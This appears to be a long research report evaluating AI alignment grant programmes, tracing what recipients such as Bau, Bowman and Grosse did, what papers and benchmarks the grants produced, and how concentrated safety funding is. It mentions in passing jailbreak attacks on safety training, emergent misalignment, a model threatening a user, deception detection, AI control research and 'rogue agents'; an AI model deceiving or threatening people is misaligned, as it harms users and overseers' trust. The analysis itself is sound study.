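Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million to anyone with a suitable project, whether or not they belonged to a university or company. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote its section on risk, worried about the limits of human feedback. They also worried that a system might learn the wrong goal, recognize that it was in training, and behave well until its developers released it.

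Applicants had to fit their project into one of four research directions. Three versions of the award list together name 28 people, including two outside those directions.

| Direction | What Open Philanthropy wanted | Recipients named |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Ways to understand how neural networks work inside | David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Yonatan Belinkov, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang |
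| Human feedback | Good training signals for tasks that people struggle to judge | Yoav Artzi, Samuel Bowman, Greg Durrett, Faramarz Fekri, Mohit Iyyer, Daniel Kang, Gabriel Recchia, Victor Veitch |
| Truthful and honest AI | Models that avoid falsehoods and report what they believe | David Blei, Peter Clark, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Tatsunori Hashimoto, He He, Dan Klein, David Krueger, Colin Raffel |
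| Measuring and forecasting risks | Evidence of how dangers change as models improve | David McAllester, Michael Wellman |
| Other | | Chelsea Finn, James Payor |

Open Philanthropy first put the total at $14.5 million, with 24 names, and raised it to $15.7 million in March 2024. By May 2025, Good Ventures put the total at $16.6 million. Ganguli, Kang and Krueger joined the list in the first revision and Belinkov in the second. The listed award date remained April 2022, so some of the later additions may have received their money much later than that and could still be spending it.

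Both revised lists also omit MacDiarmid, Wang, Recchia and Payor, the only people on the first list without an institution, and neither gives a reason. Anyone who followed up only the current list would miss them, although researchers without a university are the kind of recipient whose work is least certain to have continued.

### What happened to the recipients

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a follow-up of the whole cohort. Websites, papers and later grants give some idea of what ten of the 28 went on to do.

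| Position by 2025–26 | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| At a university and still working on alignment or interpretability | 5 | Bau, Belinkov, Ganguli, Grosse (also at Anthropic), Hadfield-Menell |
| On long-term leave and working on alignment at a company | 1 | Bowman |
| Working on a different AI safety problem | 1 | Kang |
| Lab still running, alignment work not evident | 1 | Blei |
| Some later alignment work, current position unclear | 2 | He He, Krueger |
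| Not traced | 18 | |

Five of 28 is a minimum, because the untraced people include well-known professors such as Klein and Finn, who almost certainly still have labs, and some of them may well work on alignment.

Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, the Algorithmic Alignment Group, clearly meets all three conditions. He still headed it in September 2026, and it still described its subject as making AI safer and more beneficial. Open Philanthropy had supported it again in March and September 2024. The second grant was $30,000 over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which copies the funder's records. $10,000 a year would not pay for one PhD student, so other money must have kept the group going.

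### David Bau's lab

Bau was a software engineer for more than twenty years, at companies including Microsoft and Google, before starting a PhD at MIT in 2015. Northeastern University hired him as an assistant professor in 2022, the same year Open Philanthropy made the award, so the money arrived as he was setting up a lab.

The lab has grown a lot since. Bau lists 11 PhD students and seven postdocs, the last of whom was due to start in October 2026. Three of the postdocs have moved on. Aaron Mueller became a professor at Boston University, Sam Marks went to Anthropic and Chris Wendler went to the AI company World Labs. Funders worried about a shortage of supervisors should like Mueller's move best, because he can now train his own students.

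Open Philanthropy had ruled out renewing the project grants, but said it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger ones. It gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on language models. Then in 2024 Bau became director of the National Deep Inference Fabric, a $9 million project paid for by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The project lets academics run experiments on the internals of AI models too large for their own computers. According to HigherGov, a site that tracks US government awards, NSF had raised its commitment from $1.6 million to $6.2 million.

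The lab also affects people it does not employ. In a spring 2026 course at Northeastern University, a lab member mentored each team of students, who were expected to write research papers good enough for a major conference. Bau spoke at the first two New England workshops on interpretability. Boston University hosted the third in August 2026, with nearly 300 people and more than 100 submissions.

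Bau's lab clearly still exists, and Bau still leads it. It is less clear whether all of its work counts as alignment research. Open Philanthropy included interpretability because it might expose a model's hidden failures, and one of the lab's 2026 manuscripts is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in a narrow way makes it misbehave more broadly. Another studies how AI models predict the shapes of proteins, so a strict definition of alignment research would cover only part of the lab's work.

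Judging by his talks, Bau may have turned toward alignment around the time of the grant, but the grant was not necessarily the cause. Before the award, his talk titles mostly concerned image generators, creativity and ways to explain neural networks, and none mentioned AI safety or alignment. In January 2023 he spoke to Harvard's AI alignment team about alignment and model editing, and two months later he spoke at an AI safety retreat about the need for a national research facility. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could explain the timing just as well as the grant. Bau had been publishing on interpretability since 2017 and would very likely have continued without the grant.

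### Samuel Bowman's group at New York University

Bowman was an established researcher in natural language processing when he founded the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022. He had come to think that language models might match people at most reasoning and planning within a decade or so, and that nobody was ready for the consequences. He wrote that alignment suited him because many of its open problems resembled research he already knew how to do. About a dozen researchers joined at the start. Bowman changed direction and took a lab with him, which is close to what the later open calls were meant to achieve.

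Open Philanthropy provided some of the money. Bowman wrote in a job advertisement, *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, that the funder was paying for an initial project inspired by debate between AI systems. Open Philanthropy also gave $40,000 in June 2022 for a dataset he was developing, according to Longterm Wiki.

But Bowman was already moving to Anthropic. His leave from NYU began in the summer of 2022, only months after the award. He warned applicants that he would be a less hands-on mentor for the next year and wanted people who could work fairly independently. This left the group short of the experienced supervision it was supposed to provide. NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment* shows that in 2023 he was also looking for someone to lead projects and help more junior colleagues.

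Bowman's leave became permanent in practice. He once expected it to last until at least 2025, and he continued to advise research at NYU but took no new students. He now describes himself as on long-term leave and says he led the group from 2022 to 2024. MATS's *Sam Bowman* lists him as leading a research group on AI alignment and welfare at Anthropic.

It is harder to establish what happened to the NYU Alignment Research Group after Bowman left. When the group joined an alliance of outside testers run by Microsoft, which gave it $25,000, NYU named He He and Mengye Ren as leaders alongside Bowman. He He had won her own grant in the 2022 competition, so the group did not depend on one person. Shi Feng, a postdoc whom she and Bowman co-advised, is now an assistant professor at George Washington University. In December 2025 the group still had a web page describing its work in the present tense,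 but the page referred readers to individual researchers' pages for publications and funding. The group may still be active and have neglected its website, or little of it may remain beyond the site.

Bowman still works on alignment, and his colleagues probably do too, but the group has lost its founder. Recording this as simply a success or a failure would leave out most of what happened.

### Roger Grosse in two jobs

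Grosse, also funded for interpretability, began working at Anthropic while staying at the University of Toronto, and describes himself as an associate professor at the university and a member of Anthropic's alignment science team. He used to study how neural networks learn, to make training faster and more reliable. He now applies that knowledge to alignment, which he thinks may be the most important problem to work on, given how fast AI is progressing.

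Grosse's main subject is training data attribution, which means identifying the training examples that led a model to give a particular answer. If a model threatens a user, for instance, researchers could look for the stories or web pages it learned this from. He presented this work in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (2023) while he was a visiting researcher at Anthropic. Two students from his lab, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, were also working there, and the project relied heavily on Bae's PhD research.

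The Toronto lab seems to have lasted. Grosse was still taking graduate students in September 2025, though not postdocs, according to the University of Toronto's *Graduate Students*. That year he had at least four papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, including one co-authored with Krueger, another recipient from the competition. In 2026 he was mentoring trainees in Toronto for MATS.

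He also won further funding through a senior fellowship in 2024, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*. It supports work on safety cases, the evidence developers would need to show that a powerful model is safe. The project aims to find out how a stage of training has changed a model, and to estimate the probability of very rare behaviour, such as carrying out a harmful plan, or at least set an upper limit on that probability.

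Grosse's group does about as well as Bau's on the three questions. Its change of research subject is better documented, because Grosse describes it himself, but he does not say that Open Philanthropy's grant influenced it.

### When a leader goes to a company

A company like Anthropic can give an alignment researcher its newest models, plenty of computing power and engineers to build research tools. Grosse credited Nelson Elhage with building the core infrastructure for the work on influence functions, which few university labs could have paid for. The results are also more likely to reach the people who train the models. Bowman recommended Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to readers who wanted jobs in the field, but noted that some of the labs on his list might also be doing some of the most dangerous work.

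The losses are mainly in training and independence. A professor who normally takes on two PhD students a year trains eight fewer if they stop for four years. Bowman has made up for some of this by leading a group at Anthropic and mentoring for MATS, but people trained inside a company tend to learn its methods and often stay there. A company employee is also less free to criticise their employer or spend five years on a theory the company has no obvious use for. The university may also hesitate to hire a permanent replacement for a professor who remains on leave.

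Bowman's move was probably good for the field as a whole, because he still supervises alignment researchers and has far better resources than before. Open Philanthropy had little reason to regret it, since it had accepted applications from people in industry and mainly wanted to reduce the risks from AI. A funder like Schmidt Sciences, which is trying to build up universities as a counterweight to the companies, should count the move as a loss.

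Grosse's arrangement involves less of a trade-off, because his students can use a company's resources and still earn a university degree. But it works only if the professor has enough time for both jobs and the company lets the students publish their findings. It also doesn't make the field more diverse if several university labs end up working on the same company's priorities.

The grants probably did little to cause either move. Bowman left so soon after the award that Anthropic must have been interested in him already. Grants more plausibly led junior staff to join companies. Sam Marks, for example, did a postdoc in Bau's lab and then joined Anthropic.

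### People who changed subject

Blei, a statistician and computer scientist at Columbia, is known for methods that find themes in large collections of documents. His 2022 grant was for truthful and honest AI. In August 2026 he still had a lab, and Columbia listed former members who had become professors at Harvard, Princeton, Maryland and elsewhere. The list includes their names and jobs but not their research topics, and it contains no evidence of a group working on alignment.

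Blei and his lab have clearly lasted, but their work on alignment may not have, which is the opposite of what happened at NYU. This evidence is not enough to conclude that Blei gave up alignment. He may have completed a good project on truthfulness and gone back to his main interests, which a grant for one project with no renewal encourages.

Kang moved from research on human feedback to research on AI agents' skill at cyberattacks. The grant succeeded if its aim was to recruit a safety researcher, but it apparently did not build a group working on human feedback.

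Open Philanthropy also recommended $500,000 over four years for Princeton to support teaching and research by two of Elad Hazan's graduate students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen. It said the grant was partly meant to help them explore moving from optimisation algorithms to AI alignment. The grant was separate from the competition, but it would be an unusually clean test of whether funding can bring researchers into alignment, because Open Philanthropy wrote down the change it hoped to see. It does not appear to have published whether either student made the switch.

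### The later cohorts so far

OpenAI made the first Superalignment Fast Grants payments in 2024, and the student fellowships lasted only a year. Fellows who finished in 2025 have had time to take a job or start another project, but OpenAI has not listed them, so nobody outside the programme can tell how many stayed in alignment.

The known recipients provide only incomplete evidence. EleutherAI is still active in the field, and its head, Stella Biderman, co-wrote a 2025 survey of open problems in interpretability with Bau and more than twenty others. But EleutherAI did this kind of work before OpenAI's grant. Chien-Ju Ho at Washington University and Yu Meng at Virginia would be better tests. Neither is among the project leaders identified so far from Schmidt Sciences' first round or the Alignment Project, but that means little because most of the leaders in both programmes are still unidentified.

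At least two of the 2025 Schmidt awardees, Huan Sun and Yoshua Bengio, have since won money from other funders, in Bengio's case through LawZero. This doesn't yet show that their groups have lasted. A second grant that arrives while the first is still running shows that another funder is willing to support the researcher, but it also delays the test of whether the group can survive without the original money.

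Judging the groups by their students takes even longer. An American PhD usually takes five years or more, so a student who joined one of these labs in autumn 2025 will finish in about 2030. Bau's former postdocs show how long a grant can take to produce another research leader, even when the researchers it supports already have their PhDs.

### Why these histories look better than they should

Successful groups are easier to find than ones that failed. Bau, for example, keeps a long, careful list of his papers, students and talks. A professor who tried alignment for a year and lost interest has no reason to announce it, and an independent researcher who ran out of money may leave no public record.

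This can distort a survival rate badly. Let $p$ be the true share of groups that lasted. If someone looking for them finds a share $a$ of the groups that lasted and a share $b$ of those that did not, the survival rate among the groups found will be

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Five of the ten people traced from the 2022 cohort still work on alignment or interpretability at a university, but the true share could be well above or below 50%. The search for them was uneven, and some of the untraced professors may write little about themselves. As an example of how uneven tracing can skew the result, if half the groups lasted, and a search finds 80% of those but only 20% of the rest, then 80% of the groups it finds will have lasted.

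The other distortion is that Open Philanthropy chose people who looked likely to succeed, many of whom had other support. Bowman won a prestigious early-career award from NSF in 2021, according to NYU's *Sam Bowman*. Grosse was a founding member of the Vector Institute, a large AI centre in Toronto. Bau had a faculty job. All three research groups would probably have existed in 2026 even without Open Philanthropy's grants.

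The grants could still have changed what those groups worked on, which matters more. Bowman's account is weak evidence against this. He explained at length that he was starting an alignment lab because of the pace of AI progress and the dangers he foresaw, and he mentioned Open Philanthropy's money mainly to tell other researchers that they could apply for it too. Without the money he might have moved more slowly or hired fewer people, but he seems to have already decided to start the lab.

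Solving this problem would require a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out, but following the winners more closely would at least fill in the 18 blanks. Open Philanthropy required a three-page progress report every six months and a final report, so it should know a good deal about what each group did with the money. But the reports stop when the grant ends, so they don't show whether the group lasted after that. Emailing each recipient two years later to ask who still worked in the group, and on what, would have taken little effort.

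## What research the grants produced

The grants paid for some useful research. Theorists funded by OpenAI helped explain when a strong AI model can outperform its weaker teacher. Government testers have examined new models before release using benchmarks that Open Philanthropy funded. The overall results are much harder to judge, because no funder appears to have published a full list of the work its grants produced.

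### Tracing a paper to a grant

Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, so acknowledgements are the best public evidence of what a grant supported. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), for example, Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda credited a Superalignment Fast Grant. The paper linked attacks that defeat a model's safety training to shortcuts the training can take, and proposed a prototype for deeper training. According to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI has also given Panda a grant to protect models against this kind of attack.

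Many acknowledgements make it hard to tell what a particular grant contributed. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) credits Open Philanthropy without naming a call. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) credits a "Schmidt Sciences SAFE-AI Grant" along with German, Canadian, American and Swiss funders, and *SoSBench* (2025) lists "Schmidt Science" next to the US Navy's research office, the Air Force and NASA. None of these papers shows how much each funder paid. If every funder on such a list counts the paper as its own, the same research will be counted several times.

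A grant can also get credit for work that was nearly finished when the money came. OpenAI planned to pay its first grants by mid-April 2024. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) acknowledges a Fast Grant but was released that May, so most of the research was probably already done. The acknowledgment does provide information missing from OpenAI's accounts. The three researchers worked at MIT and Northwestern, and OpenAI's 2024 tax return lists neither university as a recipient of Superalignment money.

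A researcher's grant may not have paid for everything they published on the subject. Daniel Kang, for example, received money from Schmidt Sciences to measure AI agents' skill at cyberattacks. A few months later, Kang co-wrote *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which corrected a cybersecurity benchmark. The topics are close, but Kang may have had other funding for the paper.

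Acknowledgements don't cover software, failed experiments or unpublished work. For example, Coefficient Giving noted that testers had used some tasks from its 2023 benchmark call privately, so those tasks may never appear in a paper. Final reports would cover much of this, but the funders generally don't publish them. Grantee pages tend to describe plans. FAR.AI's page describes what its four named recipients intend to do and gives no results.

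### When a student can outgrow its teacher

When OpenAI reported the original weak-to-strong experiments, it wrote that people would need to know when and why the method works before they could trust it. Lang and colleagues tried to explain this with a proof and a small experiment on film reviews.

The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A student was trained on those labels. A good student should correct some of the rule's mistakes and label the reviews that the rule left unlabeled.

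Some students can do neither. A model that only counts words can copy the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", without learning anything else. A model with a better grasp of language tends to treat paraphrases alike, which makes the teacher's mistakes harder to copy. For example, the rule labels a negative review containing "an incredible waste of money" as positive, but correctly labels a paraphrase that uses "horrible" instead. A student that gives both reviews the same label has to disagree with the teacher on one of them. If correctly labelled paraphrases are common enough, the student does best by disagreeing with the teacher's mistakes.

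Lang and colleagues called the property that makes this possible expansion, and measured it with a number $c$. Take any large enough group of correctly labelled reviews from those a student might get right. The share of mislabelled reviews with a paraphrase in that group must be more than $c$ times the group's share of all correctly labelled reviews. A high $c$ therefore means that the teacher's mistakes have many correctly labelled neighbours. Under some further conditions, the student's true error rate satisfies

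$$e_{\text{true}} \le e_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + r$$

Here $e_{\text{teacher}}$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate, and $r$ is a penalty for students that give paraphrases different answers. Without expansion, the tightest limit anyone could give on the student's error is $e_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha$. When $c$ is above two-thirds, the middle term is negative and the limit with expansion can fall below the teacher's error rate.

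| Reviews that were really | Expansion $c$ | Teacher's error | Limit on student's error | Student's actual error | Student's error on reviews the rule skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student's errors are the worst from five training runs, and the limits come from a slightly tighter version of the formula. As the theory predicted, the student corrected the rule-based teacher on negative reviews. The theory did not guarantee this for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the teacher. On reviews that the teacher skipped, the student easily beat random guessing.

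Lang and colleagues described their experiments as limited in scope, and labelling film reviews is very different from supervising superhuman AI. A more basic problem is that calculating $c$ requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong. That is easy with film reviews, but people supervising a superhuman system would often not know which of their own judgements were wrong. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why the method can work than for checking whether it has worked on such a system.

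Other groups have built on the theory. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, extended the proof and looked for the kind of data that helps most. They found that the most helpful examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use to choose a label, and a hard pattern that only the strong model can learn from. When they used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to teach an 8-billion-parameter model on 19 language datasets, the larger model's gains generally grew with the share of such examples. They thanked the US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and a Wisconsin foundation, so the paper is good evidence that researchers outside OpenAI's programme found the theory useful.

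In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of saved versions of two families of language models from different points in pre-training. Students outperformed their teachers only when taken from a late enough point. Yao and colleagues cited Lang and colleagues' theory but studied how a model changes during training instead. Nicholas Tomlin's FAR.AI project on superhuman game-playing systems also uses weak-to-strong generalization.

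### Benchmarks for AI agents

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call produced the work with the clearest practical use. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records that a project led by Percy Liang received $2,937,000 through the call in July 2024. The grant appears to have funded Cybench, which government testers used alongside LAB-Bench on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that Cybench measures skills a dangerous hacker would need but does not directly test whether a model can find the most valuable kind of unknown security flaw.

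*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested how much ordinary office work AI agents could do alone. Its acknowledgements list a grant from Open Philanthropy without naming the call, but its subtitle repeats the call's phrase about "consequential" real-world tasks. The team built an imaginary software company with its own code store, shared files, project tracker and chat system. Agents had to complete 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and project management, and could message colleagues played by another AI model for information.

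To choose the setting, Xu and colleagues looked up jobs in a US government database and multiplied the number of people in each by the median salary. They excluded physical work and settled on a software company, where an agent could attempt tasks from several of the most valuable jobs. They divided each task into checkpoints worth a number of points and gave partial credit:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times \text{finished}$$

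"Finished" is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, so an agent that earns eight of ten points scores only 40%. Partial work earns so little because most employers have little use for a task that is nearly done. In a later version of the paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of twelve models, finishing 30.3% of the tasks and scoring 39.3% with partial credit. Agents have improved so much since then that these figures mainly show what they could do in 2025. Xu and colleagues warned that their tasks were mostly well-defined office and coding work, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

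Open Philanthropy also made a smaller grant from the call to an individual, Matthew Kenney, who received $397,350 to test whether agents could speed up AI research itself. This grant probably funded *ML Research Benchmark* (2024), which credits Open Philanthropy's money with making the research possible. Few other papers claim so directly that the work depended on a grant, although people tend to be generous in acknowledgements. *ML Research Benchmark* also thanks Ajeya Cotra, who announced the call, for feedback.

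A widely used benchmark can still be unsound. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, the scoring could misjudge whether an agent had succeeded, and in seven, the tasks had faults. On an airline customer service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some requests were impossible, and the scoring counted silence as a correct refusal. On another benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. The paper had more than twenty authors, including several from the UK AI Security Institute. It suggests that a funder paying $3 million for a benchmark should set some of the money aside for people who will try to break it.

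### Fewer questions for the same answer

Schmidt Sciences wanted its first round of grants to put the testing of language models on a firmer scientific basis. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) addresses one of the practical obstacles, the amount of testing needed to predict how well a larger model will perform. Researchers may test thousands of checkpoints (saved versions of models from different stages of training) on tens of thousands of questions.

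Truong and colleagues borrowed a method from the design of school exams, called item response theory. It gives every model an ability $\theta$ and every question a difficulty $z$, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(\theta - z)}}$$

The number $d$ measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If $d$ is 1 and the model's ability is two points higher than the difficulty, the chance is 88%. Once researchers know each question's difficulty, they can test a new model on only the questions that reveal most about its ability, as some computerised exams do.

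The team tried this with 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Fifty questions per benchmark, out of an average of nearly 3,800, were enough to match or beat the usual method. The team also used the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, which contains more information than whether the model was right or wrong. In simulations, this cut the number of models needed to work out the questions' difficulty by a factor of 30 to 60.

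The saving is smaller for a new benchmark, because someone must first test enough models to learn how hard the questions are. The team also studied how much a model gains from repeated attempts at a question, but those results are preliminary and cover only 12 models and 120 questions. The method could help a safety team test a model more often during training, but it cannot fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

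Schmidt Sciences' *Scientific Outputs* lists the paper under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, and the paper's acknowledgements name Schmidt Sciences as one of about nine funders. The research had begun earlier, with a forerunner called *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (March 2025). Sanmi Koyejo, an author of both papers, credited the National Science Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, Stanford and Google for support in the earlier one. Schmidt's grant probably helped an existing group continue and extend its work.

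The first papers connected with the UK's Alignment Project also appeared in 2026: Arcadia Impact's *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and the paper on mechanism design by Bergemann, Koh and Morris. Both are too recent to judge by how other researchers have used them.

### What the funders checked and what they published

Most of the funders asked grantees for enough information to evaluate their own programmes. They have published very little of it.

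| Funder | What grantees had to provide | What the funder has published about results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Quarterly emails, a final write-up and public results | No evaluation or list of papers |
| Open Philanthropy | In the 2021–22 competition, reports every six months and at the end | Examples of grants, and a short account of how testers used two benchmarks from the 2023 call |
| Schmidt Sciences | Evidence of progress before each year's payment | Selected papers and an impact report |
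| UK AI Security Institute | Monthly claims for payment, milestones and a final report | Descriptions of projects; no evaluation yet |

OpenAI told its grantees that it expected "great technical research" above all. The papers by Qi, Panda and Lang suggest that it got some. The team that chose the grants disbanded before most of the results came in, and nobody still at the company may have read all the final write-ups.

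Coefficient Giving has come closest to a public assessment. When it launched a new call on testing in 2025, it said that models had nearly mastered some existing benchmarks and that others were not hard enough to show whether a model could cause a catastrophe. It was arguing for funding more benchmarks, and it did not assess which of its $25 million in earlier grants had worked.

Schmidt Sciences said its first impact report centred on its grantees' stories. Stories can show why a result matters, but the funder chooses which ones to tell. Its public lists include four outputs from the 47 projects in its trustworthy AI programme, two from 2025 and two from the first half of 2026. One of the 2026 papers is about AI agents that could power adaptable computer worms. Schmidt calls these lists a selection, so the programme has almost certainly produced more, and four papers are no basis for judging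 it. One line on what each of the 47 projects found, including those that found nothing, would be more useful than another set of highlights.

### Whether the research stayed relevant

Of the research the grants produced, benchmarks have become outdated fastest. In 2023 Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks to take a skilled professional at least a few hours. Barely a year later, its new call asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days or longer. Coefficient Giving cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best models scored under 2% at its release and OpenAI's o3 soon scored 25%. Models have since nearly solved it. A benchmark can still be worth its cost if governments use it for a year or two at the right time, as they did with Cybench, but a university lab that takes two years to build one may finish too late.

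The theory of weak-to-strong generalization has stayed relevant longer because it doesn't depend on a particular model. Funders have also added research topics as companies' use of AI has changed. In 2026, for example, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners argued that studying the safety of individual models was no longer enough, because agents working for different people had begun to interact.

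OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences all asked for interpretability research, and Schmidt opened a separate call for it in 2026. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would stop aiming mainly for a full explanation of how neural networks work, a goal it had found very difficult. The team would concentrate on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. Work on tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text had gone better. Anthropic already uses these tools in some of its monitoring, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

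Much of the funded research is still relevant. Schmidt's 2026 call was about detecting deception, which fits Anthropic's new priorities well, and much of Open Philanthropy's 2025 list was about using a model's internal activity to predict or change its behaviour. Labs that promised to understand a whole network by analysing it piece by piece are in a worse position. If a well-funded team with direct access to its own company's models found this too hard, a small academic group working with an open model needs a good reason to expect a different result.

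There is also a case for funding outside groups to do the work that companies have stopped doing. An 18-month horizon makes sense for a company because it has to protect the models it is about to release, but a tenured professor can spend ten years on a problem. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its grant to the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences compared the way companies build advanced AI to alchemy, which did not become chemistry through a focus on what would work within 18 months.

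The main objection is that AI systems may become dangerous before a slow theory is ready, and most unusual ideas will fail however much time they get. But universities are poorly placed to compete on practical tools. They lack the newest models, and a company can put a dozen engineers on a promising method within a week. A university group that follows Anthropic's new priorities will often do the same work later and with less computing power. Open calls are better used to fund people who have a different idea and a clear way to tell, before the grant ends, whether it is making progress.

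## How far new groups depend on one funder

A group that wants to try an idea the AI companies have dropped still needs funding, which in AI safety usually comes from Coefficient Giving. The 2025 figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million of philanthropic giving, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or 72%. The next-largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, moved about $60 million.

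The 72% figure is rough. About $85 million of Coefficient Giving's money came from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and leaving it out lowers the share to 67%. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, which would put the share at 69%. Some grants may also be counted twice, once when a funder pays an intermediary and once when the intermediary pays a researcher. The list covers only philanthropy, so it leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams.

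Alignment research is a small part of these totals. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Transformer, a publication about AI, disclosed that Open Philanthropy was also its own main funder. Coefficient Giving's figure for that year is $168 million, but it includes security and fieldbuilding, such as training programmes. Nobody has published matching figures for the other funders, so Open Philanthropy's share of alignment funding can't be calculated from the $12 million. One new programme can still matter a lot, since the UK's Alignment Project started with £15 million (about $20 million), more than Transformer's estimate of Open Philanthropy's spending in 2024.

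### The effective number of funders

Manifund's grant database, Trace, covers more than 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. Counting them this way gives someone who donated $5,000 the same weight as Coefficient Giving. A better measure is the effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

$$N = \frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2}$$

If four funders each provide a quarter of a group's money, $N$ is 4. If one provides nearly all of it, $N$ is close to 1, however many others make small gifts. A group with shares of 40%, 30% and 30% has

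$$N = \frac{1}{0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{1}{0.34} \approx 2.9$$

Now suppose the second funder is a regrantor spending the first one's money. The first funder's real share is 70%, and

$$N = \frac{1}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{1}{0.58} \approx 1.7$$

The 2.9 is a fair measure of how many grantmakers can approve an application, because regrantors make their own choices. A researcher rejected by Coefficient Giving's staff could still win a grant from FAR.AI, which regrants $12 million of Coefficient Giving's money. The 1.7 is a better guide to what would happen if that money stopped.

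Timaeus, an alignment group that began with a small Manifund grant, raised $599,700 in 2023, mostly from three programmes. Counting each programme separately, its effective number of funders was 1.8. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both its own $426,000 and the $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants as Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn therefore supplied 76% of the total, which lowers the effective number to 1.6. In the same round, Tallinn paid Apollo Research through three channels.

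For philanthropic AI safety funding as a whole, the effective number of funders was 1.8, based on 2025 figures. Even the large funds are less separate than they look, because they share donors. On 30 September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund published the results of its main 2026 round, which recommended about $63 million. According to Manifund, $29 million of that came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money.

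### Four nonprofits

American nonprofits publish tax returns that show their total income but usually not their donors' names. Each share below is therefore the amount given in a funder's grant records or announcements, divided by what the organisation raised. None of the four organisations is a typical winner of an open call, because most winners are university labs or have published no accounts.

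| Organisation | Period | Largest known funder | Approximate share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | 56% | Donations that year |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | 76% | Money raised that year |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Up to 96% | Commitments, some lasting several years |
| BlueDot Impact | To September 2026 | Coefficient Giving | At least 36% | All money raised |

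Redwood Research, which did much of the early work on AI control, received $9.4 million in donations in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* (2026) records a $5.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy in June 2023, which would be 56% of that year's donations if Redwood counted the whole grant as 2023 income. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky also sat on Redwood's board until November 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls, stayed on it until August 2024.

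Coefficient Giving has since paid for Redwood to grow much larger. It awarded the group $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and by September 2026 it described a grant of more than $70 million over two years. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024. An organisation that grows this fast on one funder's money has few alternatives if the funder withdraws, because hardly anyone else in the field could cover its payroll.

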